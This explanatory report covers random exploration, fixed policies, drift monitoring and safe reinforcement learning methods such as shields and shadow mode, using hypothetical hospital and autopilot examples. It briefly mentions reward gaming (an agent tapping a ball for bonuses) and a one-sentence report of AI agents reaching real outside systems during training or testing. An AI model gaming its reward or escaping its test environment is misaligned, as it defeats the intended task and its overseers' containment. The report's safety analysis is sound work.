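# Random exploration in safety-critical systems, and how to monitor control components that do not adapt

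## Exploration, fixed policies and monitoring: the basic terms

Random exploration means choosing some of a system's actions at random so that the system, or its operators, can learn what those actions do. It is a standard part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Designers usually avoid it in safety-critical systems, where a wrong action can injure someone or wreck a plant. Instead, they fix the rule for choosing actions before the system goes into service and don't change it afterwards. Conditions keep changing, however, as hospitals admit different patients, valves wear and airlines change their routes. Someone therefore has to check whether the rule still works, which is difficult because a rule that always picks the same action in the same situation produces no evidence about the alternatives.

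### Policy, action, outcome and reward

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how an agent, the program that makes the decisions, uses one. The agent keeps a summary of its situation, called the state, and the policy takes this state and returns an action. The action affects the environment, and the agent uses a new observation to update the state. The reward is a number that scores each action in each state. The goal is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the whole run of decisions, so an action that earns less reward now can still be the right one if it leads to better states later.

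An outcome is what happens, such as a patient recovering or a tank overflowing, and a reward is the score that a designer assigns to it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, points out that the statistician's "outcome" has no single counterpart in reinforcement learning. The reward covers one period, the return adds up the rewards from some moment onwards (usually giving later ones less weight), and the value of a state is the expected return from it. If the reward is badly chosen, an agent can score well without producing the outcome that people wanted. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

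A hypothetical hospital illustrates these terms, with invented round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The hospital sees 10,000 patients a year. Software computes a risk score for each patient, flags 2,000 as high-risk and starts a preventive treatment for them. The treatment reduces the share of flagged patients who suffer an adverse event, such as a dangerous infection, from 40% to 20%, so the expected number of events in this group falls from 800 a year to 400.

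Here the action is to treat or not to treat, the outcome is an event or no event, and the policy is "treat whoever has a flag". The reward could be −1 for each event and 0 otherwise, though a designer worried about side effects would also subtract something for each treatment. The example is simpler than most of reinforcement learning in one respect, because treating one patient does not affect which patient arrives next. Rawat uses the usual name for such a one-step problem, a contextual bandit. The 40% is an assumption. Only the 20% would appear in the hospital's own records, because the hospital treats every flagged patient.

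In a variant of the example, the software only advises and clinicians decide. They follow the advice 90% of the time, so about 1,800 of the flagged patients receive the treatment and about 200 do not.

### Why trial and error needs exploration

A program that learns from experience estimates how good each action is, and it can improve an estimate only by seeing that action's results. The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest estimate so far, which engineers call the *greedy* choice. Under this rule, a single unlucky result can make the program permanently avoid the best action.

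Suppose drug A helps 50% of patients and drug B helps 70%, and a program without these figures tries each drug once. With probability 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, A works and B fails. The program then estimates A's success rate at 100% and B's at zero, so the greedy rule gives the next patient A. A's average will fall towards 50% as failures come in, but it can never reach zero because it includes the first success. The program therefore never tries B again, however many patients it treats.

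*Exploration* is the remedy: taking an action to learn its effect, although it is not the one the system currently rates best. The simplest version is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With a small probability, written ε (epsilon), the program takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the best one it knows. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the rule out for a set of |A| possible actions:

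- the best-rated action has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A|;
- every other action has probability ε/|A|.

The best-rated action gets an extra ε/|A| because the random draw can land on it too. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. In the drug example, B would then go to about 50 of the next 1,000 patients, which is almost certainly enough to reveal that it beats A. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, instead has the random draw range over only the *other* actions, which doubles B's share to 0.10. A reader who finds "epsilon = 0.1" in a system's documentation therefore needs to find out which version its engineers used.

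Epsilon-greedy choice ignores how far apart the actions' estimated rewards are. In Murphy's example with two actions and ε = 0.1, the action with the lower estimate has a probability of 0.05 whether the estimates are 4.90 and 5.10 or 1.00 and 9.00. Boltzmann exploration, which ties each action's probability to its estimated reward, gives that action 0.45 in the first case and almost zero in the second, at the setting Murphy uses. If ε stays constant, an epsilon-greedy program also keeps trying every action at the same minimum rate, however much it has learned, so designers often lower ε towards zero as learning goes on.

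*Random exploration* is exploration in which actions are chosen at random. Exploration can also be done without chance. Rawat mentions upper-confidence-bound methods, which pick the action with the highest plausible reward, given the data. An action with few trials has a wide range of plausible rewards, so these methods tend to try it.

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, every action has some probability of occurring in every situation. *Learning to Play* calls such a policy "soft". The hospital's policy is not soft, because it always treats flagged patients. If the hospital adopted the epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, random draws would leave about 100 of the 2,000 flagged patients untreated each year, and an ethics committee might object to that.

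The 200 untreated patients in the variant with clinicians do not count as exploration. A doctor who departs from the advice usually does so because she believes it is wrong for this patient, not at random or to find out what happens without the treatment.

### Reacting, adapting and exploring

A system can respond to its surroundings without adapting or exploring, though people often describe such systems as "adaptive" or "learning". A thermostat that heats below 20 degrees and stops above that responds to the temperature, but its rule stays the same from year to year, and it never turns the heating on as an experiment.

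A thermostat with a memory could record how long the house takes to warm up on cold mornings and use these records to work out when to start heating so that the house is warm by seven. Its rule changes with the data, so it adapts. It still does not explore, because every morning it starts at the time it currently estimates to be best. It would explore only if on some mornings it started half an hour late to test whether the family's comfort depends on the earlier start.

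The formal distinction between reacting and adapting rests on two functions. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, define a *policy* as a mapping from the agent's present state to actions (or probabilities of actions), and a *learning rule* as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions to policies (or probabilities of policies). The plain thermostat has a policy but no active learning rule, while the thermostat with a memory has both.

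The word "adaptive" means different things in different fields. Rawat notes that the prescription in a dynamic treatment regime responds to the patient's recorded history, and statisticians may call it adaptive for that reason. An adaptive experiment changes the odds of each treatment as results accumulate. A program doing online reinforcement learning changes its own rule as it gathers experience. Under the definitions used here, a treatment regime that was worked out once from old data and never changed only reacts, however closely it tracks the patient.

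Learning from data does not require exploration either. In *offline* reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of past records and cannot gather more. In a more ordinary case, the hospital's analysts could refit the risk score every January on the previous year's files. The new score might differ a good deal from the old one, even though no patient was given a treatment in order to learn from the result. The actions recorded in the files limit what the analysts can learn this way.

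The reverse combination, exploring without adapting, is less familiar. A policy can include a small random element while its parameters never change. Any learning is then left to the people who read the system's records.

### Fixed components

A *fixed component* is a part of a system whose parameters and rules do not change while it is in use. An *adaptive component* changes its parameters or rules while in use, based on the data it receives. Engineers tend to call fixed components "frozen", and regulators call them "locked".

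Regulators have used the term "locked" since at least 2019, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A locked algorithm can be as simple as a look-up table or as complex as a classifier with many parts, and it may have been produced by machine learning. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It first learns how to change, and then an update puts the new version into use, so the same input can produce different outputs before and after the update.

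The FDA's definition of "locked" requires that an algorithm not change with use and that it always give the same output for the same input. A policy with unchanging parameters and a built-in random draw does not change with use, but its output for a given input will sometimes vary. This report counts such a policy as a fixed component, although it is not locked under a literal reading of the FDA's definition.

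A locked algorithm can still have successive versions. The FDA paper allows for manual updates, with validation, and the January refit would count as one, since the score is fixed from February to December and people replace it in January. Whether the whole arrangement "adapts" depends on where one draws its boundary. Behdin and colleagues concede this when they accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, though they object that human experts outside the system usually decide when it runs. A fixed component can also be part of a system that adapts, as when the hospital's risk score stays the same while its nurses learn which flags to take seriously.

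### Train first, then fix

Reinforcement learning systems usually do all their exploring before deployment. Rawat divides a system's life into a training phase, when the agent interacts with an environment and updates its parameters, and an execution phase, when the policy makes decisions without further updates. The training environment is nearly always a simulator, where a disastrous action wastes only computing time. A typical project starts from historical records, refines the policy in simulation and then deploys it with its parameters frozen. *Position* calls this *train-then-fix* and cites examples from throughout the field's history: TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself, AlphaGo in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the machines that hold fusion plasma in magnetic fields. There are exceptions,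 such as a hotel pricing system described by Rawat that kept revising its estimates from actual returns during live operation.

Fixing a policy normally involves two steps, though a team could take either one without the other. *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows both. The program in the study learns to solve mechanics problems, such as finding the curve down which a bead slides fastest. After training, the researchers freeze the network's parameters, which ends adaptation. They also set ε to 0, which ends exploration, so the program takes the best-rated action at every step.

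Medicine follows the same pattern. The FDA reported in 2019 that the machine-learning software it had cleared or approved typically contained only locked algorithms, and *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to the regulation of radiological products, likewise classes most authorised algorithms as locked. Behdin and colleagues argue against locking wherever a trustworthy reward signal remains available after deployment. Most mathematical guarantees in reinforcement learning, as Rawat warns, concern the training phase. Even defenders of locking therefore need a further argument to extend those guarantees to performance in service.

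### Drift and monitoring

The further argument has to assume that conditions in deployment resemble those in training, and *drift* can break that assumption. Drift is any change over time in the inputs, in the effects of actions, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The hospital could encounter all three. If a new nursing home opens nearby, the average patient gets older, which changes the inputs. If the infection becomes resistant to the preventive drug, the treatment no longer halves the risk. If better hygiene on the wards lowers the risk for everybody, a score that used to correspond to a 40% risk could now correspond to 25%.

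The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* (2024), an educational resource without legal force, defines "data drift" more narrowly, as a change in the distribution of inputs alone. Its examples include changes in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods. Drug resistance could make a treatment policy less effective without changing that distribution. The inputs can also shift harmlessly if the policy works as well for the new patients as for the old.

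*Monitoring*, in the same glossary, means regularly collecting and analysing data on a deployed system to evaluate how well it works in real-world settings. Its aims include catching a decline in performance, spotting misuse and dealing with safety problems. Monitoring does not change the component. An adaptive component alters itself in response to new data, but when a component is fixed, people have to notice problems in the data and decide what to do.

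Much monitoring relies on records that normal operation produces. *Active monitoring* collects evidence of performance that those records lack. For instance, the hospital might randomly select 200 unflagged patients each year and have a physician examine them thoroughly, to estimate how many high-risk patients the score misses. The random selection only determines who gets the extra examination. If the physician finds nothing alarming, the patient's treatment stays as the policy prescribes.

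## When random exploration is unacceptable

On a live system, a random action reaches a patient, an aircraft or a chemical plant, and the designers have to decide whether to allow it at all. Six questions help them decide:

- Can anyone undo the harm that a wrong action does?
- Can the operators put the system back into a good state after a bad one?
- Have the people at risk agreed to an experiment?
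- Can anyone learn about the dangers without causing them?
- Can the operators anticipate what the system will do?
- Does the safety evidence cover the random actions, or only the policy without them?

The home thermostat passes easily, since starting the heating late as a test only leaves the family cold until the house warms up. An autopilot on a passenger flight does badly on nearly every question. Most systems fall between these two, and some answers matter more than others.

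### Irreversible harm and missing resets

Learning by trial and error makes sense when later successes can make up for early mistakes, but some mistakes are too big for that. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards.

Most learning theory assumes that a program can recover from any error. Researchers usually judge a learning program by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it collects while learning and the reward a better policy would have collected. The typical guarantee is that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this permits any number of mistakes, however costly, as long as the average still goes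 to zero. For example, a controller could meet this standard even if it destroyed a reactor vessel on its first day, provided it ran the replacement without error from then on.

Many training methods also rely on a reset, which returns the program to a starting point after each attempt. Real equipment often has no reset. If a wrong temperature makes the contents of a pipeline solidify, the mistake may not injure anyone, but the plant stands idle for weeks and the program learns nothing meanwhile.

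### Consent, warning signs and predictable behaviour

Patients generally expect the treatment their doctors think best, so anyone who replaces it with a random choice owes them an explanation beforehand. Bystanders are a harder case, because nobody can ask everyone under a flight path whether they accept an experiment with the autopilot.

Whether exploration is needed depends on how a danger can be discovered. If a handbook lists a harmful combination of drugs, the designers can forbid it without any patient having to try it. Other dangers develop gradually, as when the level in a tank rises towards the rim, so a program can learn from near misses. The worst dangers give no warning, so exploration can reveal them only by causing an accident.

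Random actions also make a system harder to supervise. The US rules for large passenger aircraft, published in the eCFR, require equipment to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" wherever this matters to the operation, and to let the crew intervene. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), uses the same words. Neither passage mentions randomness, and a random adjustment too small for a pilot to notice might well comply. But a noticeable one looks like a fault. The crew may switch off an autopilot that is working as designed, or get used to odd behaviour and miss a real fault later. In the hypothetical hospital, a nurse who finds a flagged patient without a treatment order would probably assume that somebody forgot it and add it, which would protect the patient but spoil the experiment.

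Safety evidence normally applies only to the policy that was tested. If engineers test a controller with ε at zero and then switch on random exploration in service, the test results contain no information about the random actions, because the policy never took them in the tests. The engineers could instead test with exploration switched on. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* random actions cause no catastrophe, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the probability of catastrophe per random action is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one random action in a million is catastrophic, they would need about three million random actions without a catastrophe, in situations like those the system will meet in service.

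Some of these problems have remedies. A hospital can ask for consent, an airline can brief its pilots, and engineers can extend their tests, but none of these measures can undo a crash. The case for refusing random exploration is therefore strongest when a single action can do irreversible harm and nobody can tell beforehand which actions are dangerous. If designers can identify the dangerous actions, they may be able to block them and let the program experiment with the rest.

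### Twenty untreated patients

Even a low exploration rate can harm patients. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's software randomly withholds the treatment from 1% of the 2,000 patients flagged each year. (With two actions, this means ε = 0.02 under the epsilon-greedy rule.) Then 20 patients a year go untreated. Their risk is 40% instead of 20%, so the hospital should expect about 4 extra events among them each year (8 instead of 4).

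In return, the hospital gets an estimate of the event rate without treatment. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. If 8 of the 20 patients suffer an event, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 61%. The interval includes the 20% rate of the treated patients, so after a year of withholding an effective treatment the hospital might still be unable to show that it works.

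The hospital would need about 96 untreated patients to bring the standard error down to 5 points. At an exploration rate of 1%, this would take almost five years and lead to about 19 extra events, compared with one year and about 20 extra events at 5%. A lower rate spreads the harm over a longer time but doesn't reduce the total harm needed to reach a given precision. It is also less suitable for a changing hospital, because a five-year average may not describe the risk in any one year.

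### Fifty decisions a second

The second calculation involves a rarer but far worse harm. A hypothetical autopilot makes 50 decisions a second and picks 0.1% of them at random. One random action in 10,000 leads to a situation from which the aircraft cannot recover. In an hour the autopilot makes 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 decisions, of which 180 are random. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore 180 / 10,000 = 0.018 an hour, or about one every 56 hours of flight.

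The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or less, and the autopilot's rate is 18 million times as high as that.

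The target goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They divided this equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions, or 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA warns that the figure is not a goal for accident rates and that meeting it is not enough to show compliance. A deliberate random action is also not a failure in the usual sense, so the comparison only gives an idea of scale. A more relevant requirement in the same guidance is that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. An autopilot that could destroy the aircraft with one random command would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

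The weakest number in the calculation is the one in 10,000, which is invented and may be far too high, since a command that lasts a fiftieth of a second hardly moves a large aircraft before the next command corrects it. But even if only one random action in 10 billion were unrecoverable, the rate would still be 18 times the target. To meet the target with the original one in 10,000, the designers would have to limit the autopilot to one random action per 100,000 flight hours, and it would learn almost nothing.

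### Why sustained exploration can be worse

Isolated random actions tend to cancel out or get corrected, which makes them fairly harmless but also a slow way to learn. Researchers have therefore designed methods that follow one exploratory plan over many steps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) reviews one of these methods, Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis about the environment from those still plausible. The program then acts for an interval as if that hypothesis were true, and the intervals get longer over time. If the hypothesis is wrong, all the errors in an interval can push in the same direction.

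An aircraft that accelerates downwards at one metre per second squared drops 0.2 millimetres in a fiftieth of a second. In two seconds, 100 times as long, it drops two metres, 10,000 times as far.

A similar effect occurs in medicine. Suppose a course of antibiotics consists of 20 doses and a program randomly omits 1% of doses. If it decides separately for each dose, fewer than 2 patients in 100 miss more than one. If it decides once per patient whether to withhold the entire course, 1 patient in 100 gets no antibiotic. Both methods omit the same number of doses on average, so a limit on the exploration rate alone would not distinguish them.

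One advantage of a plan over a series of random actions is that people can examine it first. Test pilots also explore in a sustained way, but engineers review each manoeuvre beforehand. The danger is greatest when the program chooses its own plan and nobody reviews it.

### What the theory rules out

A cleverer exploration method does not remove the basic difficulty. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which a program has two actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the program has no information about which is which. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, and ignoring it risks missing permanent high reward, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

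Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment with computable probabilities, such an agent's policy eventually does as well as is still possible from wherever the agent has ended up. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. In the strong version, the agent's shortfall from the best still possible goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no policy earns nearly the maximum reward for ever. Then, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or a strongly optimal agent reaches a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to cause it. The result is slightly weaker for the weak version, in which only the average shortfall goes to zero.

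The paper's title comes from the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. The agent is then either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. For example, an aircraft that cannot crash whatever its autopilot does probably no longer flies.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that an agent that must succeed in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. If it tried some course of action only a limited number of times, it could be in an environment that matches everything it has seen but in which one more attempt would lead to maximum reward forever. The second step is a probability calculation. If an opportunity for destruction keeps recurring, and each attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1%, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%. For 1,000 attempts it is at most about 0.004%, and it approaches zero as the attempts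 continue.

The theorem does not cover ordinary epsilon-greedy programs, because they can miss very rare features and so are not asymptotically optimal in such a wide range of environments. The second step still applies to them if ε stays constant, since every short sequence of actions then has a fixed chance of occurring whenever the situation comes up. The theorem also does not imply that every learner is unsafe. Its agents may not rule out any computable environment in advance, whereas the designers of an autopilot know a good deal about aerodynamics. But the theorem does mean that designers cannot demand both safety in a dangerous environment and a guarantee of eventually finding the best policy in any environment.

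Giving up that guarantee can be sensible. Cohen and colleagues give an example with one action that always pays 0.5 and another that pays nothing until some unknown time, then pays 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to this change never happening. With the discounting they use, trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.5. An agent that weighs these probabilities stops exploring and accepts that it may miss the higher reward.

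The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds a mentor, a supervisor who shows the program what to do when it asks. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the program's. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalization*, meaning that if the program copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the loss is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

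They show that safety is impossible in general, even with this help. If the program asks for help in a shrinking fraction of the steps, then in some cases it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section is no use in another. A program that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. With *L* = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, each wrong guess adds an average of 1 in 40,000 to the risk. But the program makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

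Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by further assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn when no catastrophe is possible. Their algorithm mostly follows what it has learned, asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before, and never tries an action just to see what happens. As the run gets longer, both its regret and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help go to zero.

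The rates are a reason for caution. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of requests over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. For a million steps, the upper bound is 100,000 requests in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten, though a real program might need far fewer. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a program with a careless mentor learns to be careless. The paper suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

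The 2025 paper extends the positive result to programs that must earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in settings with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make learning possible into three groups: the program can recover from every error, it has enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or it can get outside help. A team that wants to explore on a live system should be able to say which of these it relies on.

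### A drone that always opened its parachute

Random exploration can also prevent learning. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a safety switch trained for a simulated drone with six rotors. An ordinary autopilot flew the drone along a planned route inside a permitted block of airspace. At every step, the switch could leave the autopilot in control or turn off the rotors and open a parachute. The reward was −1 for leaving the airspace and a smaller penalty for opening the parachute. Without the switch, the drone left its airspace on about a quarter of flights in random winds.

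Epsilon-greedy exploration was unworkable because opening the parachute was final. A flight lasted hundreds or thousands of steps, and the program could act randomly at any of them. If ε is 0.01 and half of the random draws open the parachute, the chance that one of them does so within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Even with ε at 0.001, it is about 39%. The program therefore completes few missions and can hardly learn their value. Exploring much less does not fully solve the problem, because the mathematical guarantee for Q-learning, the method in the study, requires exploration to continue indefinitely.

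In the first experiments, Lazarus and colleagues tried several values of ε, and the parachute opened on every flight. They concluded that the random starting values of the program's parameters were a likely cause. When they set the starting values by hand to make the program less likely to open the parachute, the drone completed missions. The experiments therefore do not isolate the effect of random exploration, although the arithmetic shows that the effect is real.

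Training for the final version began with flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the boundary. Records of these flights were used to choose starting values for ordinary training. The resulting switch balanced safety and completed missions better than the simple rule did. All of this took place in simulation, where a lost mission does no damage. On a real drone, the same failed experiments would have meant a parachute landing on every flight.

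### What a clinical trial does differently

Refusing to explore can also cause harm. A fixed policy can keep giving patients an inferior treatment for years without anyone finding out, because nobody receives the alternative. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States then randomly assigned such patients to these drugs or a placebo, and two of the drugs turned out to increase deaths. If every doctor had kept prescribing them, the harm could have stayed hidden among the deaths expected after a heart attack.

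A randomized trial and an epsilon-greedy program both choose treatments by chance, so if one is acceptable and the other is not, the reason must be the conditions around the random choice. Patients in a trial normally learn beforehand that chance will decide their treatment, and they can refuse or withdraw. (Some emergency research is an exception, under special rules.) A patient whose hospital software has a small random element may never be told about it.

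A trial also needs experts to be uncertain about which option is better, a condition ethicists call *equipoise*. As long as everyone in the hypothetical hospital knows that the treatment halves the risk, an ethics committee should not approve an untreated group. If the infection became resistant and doctors began to disagree about whether the drug still worked, the committee could reasonably approve one. A trial can be ethical even when patients may die, because both options carry a risk of that irreversible harm and nobody knows which risk is greater. An epsilon-greedy program does not require equipoise, and it keeps exploring even when its value estimate for one action is far below the other's.

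Trials also end. The organisers decide in advance how many patients they need and what results would make them stop early, and in large trials an independent committee checks the data as they come in. A program with a constant ε keeps withholding the treatment after the answer is clear.

For the hospital, a trial with about 80 patients in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 40% to 20%. If everyone agreed to take part, the hospital could enrol them in about a month. If the treatment still works as well as before, the trial would cause about 16 extra events. Withholding treatment from 1% of patients would require just under 50 untreated patients for a similar chance of detection, because the treated group is so large. This would take more than two years and cause nearly 10 extra events. The trial can therefore do more harm than the software, and only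 the patients' consent and genuine doubt about the treatment can justify it.

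## Ways to learn with little or no random action on the live system

A team that rules out random actions on the live system can still learn about the alternatives in other ways. Learning from simulation or old records puts nobody at risk during the learning itself. Running a candidate policy beside the live one, without carrying out its choices, adds very little risk. If the team needs evidence from real actions, it can let a program explore within limits, but this brings back some of the risk.

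### Simulation

In a simulator, a program can try any action, and engineers can run thousands of trials of situations that are rare in real records, such as an engine failure just after take-off.

However, the program learns only what the simulator contains. Suppose the hypothetical hospital builds a simulation in which the event rate is 40% for untreated patients and 20% for treated ones. A learning program will find that the treatment halves the risk, but only because the programmers put those rates in. If resistance has made the drug useless on the real wards, the program can't discover that from the simulation, however long it trains. Simulation therefore works best where people know the underlying laws well, as in flight mechanics, and worst where the effect of the action is what they need to find out.

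Small differences between the simulator and the real system can matter too. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) say in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* that policies trained in simulation do poorly in live computer systems because the two differ. In one example, a program trained beforehand did badly when the pattern of incoming requests was far from any it had trained on. Engineers often vary friction, delays or workloads in the simulator so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. This helps if the real conditions fall within that range.

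A test environment protects outside systems only if the system being tested cannot reach them. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached real outside systems during training or testing.

### Learning from logged data

Offline reinforcement learning uses records of the real system instead of a simulator. The records show how real patients or valves responded to the actions that were taken. The program has to extrapolate the effects of all other actions, and its errors do not cancel out.

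Suppose the usual action is worth 0.7 and ten untried actions are each worth 0.5. The program estimates the untried values with a typical error of 0.2. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.81, and in about 82% of cases at least one untried action looks better than the usual one. A program that explores would correct such an overestimate by trying the action and recording the poor result, but a program that learns only from a fixed set of records can't.

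The standard remedy is to penalise uncertainty. If the program deducts 0.4 from each estimate for an untried action, it makes this mistake only about 1% of the time. But an untried action whose true value is 0.9 then beats the usual one only about one time in six, so the program will probably miss the improvement. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, describe both failures in programs that combine logged data with live experience. Some overrate actions missing from the records, and others stay so close to the records that they neglect new actions.

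The hospital's records contain no flagged patients who went untreated, so they cannot show how such patients fare without treatment. Records also become outdated. In two case studies on computer systems, Hamadanian and colleagues found that training on all historical data often worked less well than keeping a separate policy for each kind of workload.

### Running a candidate silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a candidate policy receives the live inputs and computes an action, but the system carries out the current policy's action. The team learns whether the software handles real data correctly, how fast it responds and how often the two policies' actions differ.

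A silent trial can also show which policy is better, but only for some kinds of disagreement. Suppose the hospital runs a new risk score silently for a year. Each score flags 2,000 patients, and they agree on 1,700 of them. The 300 patients whom only the new score flags go untreated, so the hospital sees what happens to them without treatment. If 105 of them (35%) suffer an event, the new score has found high-risk patients whom the live score misses. The 300 patients whom only the live score flags receive treatment. If 60 of them suffer an event, the hospital cannot tell whether the treatment prevented another 60 or whether these patients never needed it.

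The staff may find it hard to keep the test silent. If the new score gives a strong warning about an untreated patient, a doctor who sees it will want to treat the patient. If the doctor does, the hospital can no longer observe what happens without treatment.

Silent running has a further weakness in systems where one action affects the next situation, because the candidate never has to deal with the consequences of its own errors. A candidate autopilot that steered one degree off the correct heading would be about 175 metres off course after 10 kilometres. In a silent test, the live autopilot keeps the aircraft on course, so the log records only a steady disagreement of one degree.

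### Shields

A team that allows exploration on the live system has to decide which actions to forbid. A *shield* is software that stops a learning program from taking actions that a model of the system marks as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements. The shield can give the program a list of permitted actions before it chooses, if the learning method accepts such a list. Otherwise, the shield can check the program's choice and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. The program must then learn from the action the system carried out, or it will attribute the replacement's result to its own unsafe choice. Both arrangements allow random exploration to continue, but the system carries out only permitted actions.

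The running example is a delivery drone on a map of square cells, where wind may push it off course. The strictest kind of shield assumes the worst about the wind. It marks the cells with buildings as unsafe, then repeatedly marks any cell from which the wind could force the drone into a marked cell, whatever the drone does, until no more cells qualify. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the drone out of the marked cells.

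Such a shield may forbid nearly every action, since a bad enough gust can make almost any route unsafe. A more lenient shield permits an action if, by behaving as safely as possible afterwards, the program could keep the probability of a collision within the next *h* steps at or below a set limit.

The total risk can still exceed the limit, because the shield makes the same allowance at every step. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a mission has four steps, one of the available actions carries a 10% risk each time, and the limit is also 10%. The shield permits the risky action at each step because the program could play safe from then on. A program that takes it all four times runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

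In a simulated test, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the shields permitted a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over 20 steps. Tighter limits led to fewer collisions during training. The drone learned faster and received higher rewards with the 3% and 5% shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. With the zero-risk shield, it took a long detour around the building.

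These guarantees hold only as far as the model is accurate. If a building is missing from the map, the shield won't stop the drone from flying into it. A shield that is too strict does less harm, but the problem is hard to discover because the blocked actions never appear in the records. Cai and colleagues use a simpler shield, which replaces each proposed action with the nearest permitted one. Someone has to define the permitted actions in advance, which is far easier for the Atari video games in their main tests than for a hospital.

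*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, by Fulton and Platzer, describes an earlier design that also checks the model while the system runs. A monitor compares each step with the model's equations. While they match, the program may take only actions that engineers have proved safe. When they don't, the proofs no longer apply, so the program may take any action, and it tries to return to conditions that the model describes. This makes sense for a robot that has no better option, but a plant with a tested fallback controller should switch to that instead. The monitor also detects a mismatch only after the step has happened, which may be too late.

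### Requiring every plausible model to predict safety

A single model is a weak basis for safety if nobody knows how wrong it is. Some methods therefore keep a whole set of models that are consistent with the data so far, and permit a policy only if all of them predict that it is safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build on this constraint:

J(π, f) ≤ d for every model f in F.

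Here π is a policy, F is the set of plausible models, and J(π, f) is the expected total cost of one run if the system behaves as model f describes. Cost measures harm and is separate from the reward. The limit *d* is the highest expected cost the engineers accept.

The constraint guarantees that the real system's expected cost is at most *d* if that system behaves like one of the models in F, but it gives no guarantee otherwise.

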